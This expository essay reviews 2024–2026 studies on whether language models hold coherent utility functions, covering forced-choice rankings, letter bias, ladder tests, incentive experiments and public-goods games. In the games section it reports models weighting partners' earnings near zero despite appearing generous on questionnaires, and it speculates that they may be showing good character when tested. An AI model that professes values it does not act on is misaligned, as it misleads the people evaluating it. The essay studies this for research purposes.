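
The team tried to replace unwanted rankings by retraining a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the votes of a citizens' assembly simulated by another language model, using profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. So developers can change a model's answers fairly easily, but it is questionable whether a panel of simulated Americans should decide what those answers are.

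### When the answer is always "A"

Mazeika and colleagues found that in close comparisons, many models chose the same letter whichever option it labelled. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Offered $3,000 or a car, for example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers interpret the repeated letter as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

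The habit could equally express an incomplete preference, like the lawyer's between her job and a musician's. Distinguishing that from indifference would require testing whether a small improvement, such as an offer of $3,100, settled the choice. A change of $2,000 or $7,000 is too large for this test, because it would settle the choice for an indifferent agent and for many undecided ones. Recording every constant "A" as a tie assumes that preferences are complete, so the method can't show that they are. This matters for Thornley's proposal, which depends on a machine having such gaps in its preferences.

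The team also tested whether the rankings depended on wording. It translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long extracts of computer code. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated in both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the rankings are not an accident of one prompt. But a high correlation is easier to get when the list runs from prizes to catastrophes, because an asteroid strike will rank near the bottom however the question is phrased. The order of outcomes with similar utilities could still change with the wording.

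Later models fit the formula at least as well on a narrower subject. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between every possible pair from 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave, ten times each. In 99.78 per cent of the sampled triples, the preferences were not circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79 per cent of the choices. The study's design helped, because for each of 48 teaching principles Autenrieth had written one description that followed it, one that was neutral and one that broke it. A model that recognised good teaching would therefore already have a consistent ranking of much of the list.

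### A ladder of better outcomes

A utility function can fit every choice on a list and still predict the next choice poorly, as with the shopper's three baskets. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested language models on outcomes that differed slightly from those on Mazeika's list. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B, unless the improvement has an odd side effect.

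The researchers took outcomes from the list and wrote a "ladder" for each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it, changing only one feature from level to level. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, and human reviewers marked 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each level was better than the one below, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed. They compared each of the seven levels with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder, running each comparison 20 times, half in each order.

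This gives a curve of seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome, or 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passes if it never falls. For example, if a model chooses the ladder's outcome 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time as that outcome improves, the curve passes. If the fifth figure is 48 instead of 65, the curve fails, because the model chose a better outcome slightly less often.

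| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across 16 versions of the models, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. When the models compared two levels of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. The levels came out in the wrong order only when the models compared each one with something else.

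Size doesn't explain the differences, since Mini, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model, beat both the smaller and the larger one, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make their choices more orderly, but this is still a guess. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest. It helped the Nemotron and Claude models much less, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

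Passing every level is a strict requirement. Ajayi and colleagues treat a reversal as a sign of intransitive preferences, but a reversal can also occur when preferences are transitive. Suppose that level 4 of a ladder has a mean utility of 1 and a variance of 0.1, level 5 has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 1, and the fixed outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. By Thurstone's formula, level 4 beats the fixed outcome 90 per cent of the time and level 5 only 82 per cent. The curve falls even though level 5 has the higher mean utility. There is no circle, which would require the curve to cross 50 per cent in the wrong direction.

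The score can also make a model look better than it is. A flat curve passes, so a model that always rejects the ladder's outcome, however much that outcome improves, gets the maximum score. Always rejecting it may be reasonable if the alternative is saving lives. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its average curve was nearly flat, and a statistical test found a clear upward trend in only 58 per cent of its cases. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest scores, the same test found such a trend in 86 per cent of cases.

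For about 95 per cent of the ladders, knowing the level helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models respond to improvements in roughly the right direction, as an agent with a utility function would, but not reliably enough to deduce the next choice from the last. Their consistency also seems to vary by subject. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves about life and species passed, against 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. But the first figure comes from only four ladders and the second from three, so they are weak evidence about either subject.

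### Working for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models will work for what they prefer, as people usually do. They first repeated the forced choices with seven recent models, asking about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

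They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The full comparison used 8,400 pairs.

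| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize rather than low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well rather than no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize rather than no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse on these tasks, and that the judges could notice the difference. The size of the prize made no difference either. Models offered the chance to save 1,000 human lives wrote no better than models offered nothing. The models were not already doing their best, since a plea could still improve their work considerably on the same prompts. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing essays and got the same result.

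They conclude that the forced choices do not reveal desires of the sort that move animals and people. Their experiment rules out a simple version of that idea, but it tests a belief as well as a preference. For an agent that maximises expected utility,

gain from trying harder = rise in the chance of funding × [u(funded) − u(not funded)]

If extra effort raises the chance of getting a prize by 0.2, a prize worth 5 units justifies up to 1 unit of effort, and a prize worth 1 unit justifies up to 0.2. But if the model treats the sponsor as fictional, extra effort doesn't raise the chance of getting either prize, so the expected gain is zero in both cases. Ward Edwards raised the same difficulty about Mosteller and Nogee's bets.

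The harmful prizes count against this explanation, because they lowered the quality of the work even though the fictional sponsor was the same. They don't refute it, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and just mentioning one might make an essay worse. A good human translator might also do equally careful work whichever charity the client supports.

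Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' stated preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but predicted their task performance inconsistently or not at all. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), 20 models chose between two questions or two pieces of work and then had to do the one they chose. The models had similar preferences, and the more capable ones had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. This supports Mazeika's finding about capability with a more realistic test, since the choice at least determines what the model does next. It is also consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a model can consistently pick one task over another without working harder at either for a prize.

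### Selfish or short-sighted?

In a game that lasts several rounds, a poor choice may reflect poor planning rather than unusual preferences. Suppose two players each receive 10 tokens a round, and every token contributed to a common fund gives each player 0.6 tokens. Contributing all 10 leaves a player 4 tokens poorer and the other player 6 richer, so a player who cares equally about both should contribute, and a selfish one should not.

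If the partner copies whatever the player did in the previous round, a contribution of 10 tokens brings back 6 in the next round, for a net gain of 2. A selfish player who looks ahead will contribute in every round except the last, while a selfish player who considers only the present round will keep everything. An observer therefore can't tell whether a player who contributes is kind or thinking ahead, or whether one who refuses is selfish or short-sighted.

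Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their utility function assigns weights to the players' earnings, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment, and another number sets how the weight on earnings is split between self and partner. A second set of numbers describes faults in decision-making, such as ignoring later rounds, repeating the last move or choosing at random. They estimate both sets together from choices in 500 versions of each of three games: one like the example above, one about preventing a shared loss and one about managing a shared resource. The prompts specify exactly how the model's partner will behave.

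The researchers also gave the same models 15 questionnaires and choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment. When given no instructions about what to value, all three models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) looked generous in these tasks, giving their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was much lower than in the tasks.

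Poor planning can't be the whole explanation. Abels and colleagues used the questionnaires to predict the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. A model may treat a game as something to win and a questionnaire as a request to show good character. If so, neither its choices in the games nor its questionnaire answers reflect its real preferences better than the other.

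Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. But the method depends on assumptions about which faults are likely. The starting assumption is that a player looks ahead and usually picks the best move, and the estimates depart from this only as far as the choices support. With different starting assumptions, some of what now counts as selfishness might count as error.

Instructions affected the estimates more than the type of test did. When the researchers told the models which priorities to have, the estimates broadly matched, though more closely in some games than in others. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss, but 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. A company that gave this instruction to an agent managing a fishery, which is a shared resource, would be unwise to rely on results from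 the loss-prevention game.

### What each test can support

On Thoma's constructivist reading, an agent has a utility function if the function summarises its choices. Accurate predictions of held-out pairs support this claim for several recent language models, within a particular list of outcomes. Predicting choices about outcomes outside the list requires something like the ladders, where results are mixed and don't improve steadily with model size. On the realist reading, utility is something inside the agent that helps produce its behaviour, so the same values should show up when the model writes, plays games or gives advice. The evidence for this is the weakest, and it depends heavily on which behaviour researchers measure.

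A developer worried that a model values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would therefore learn more by asking it to divide a relief budget between the two countries and checking how the split changes with the number of people in danger. Asking it about more pairs of lives won't settle the matter.
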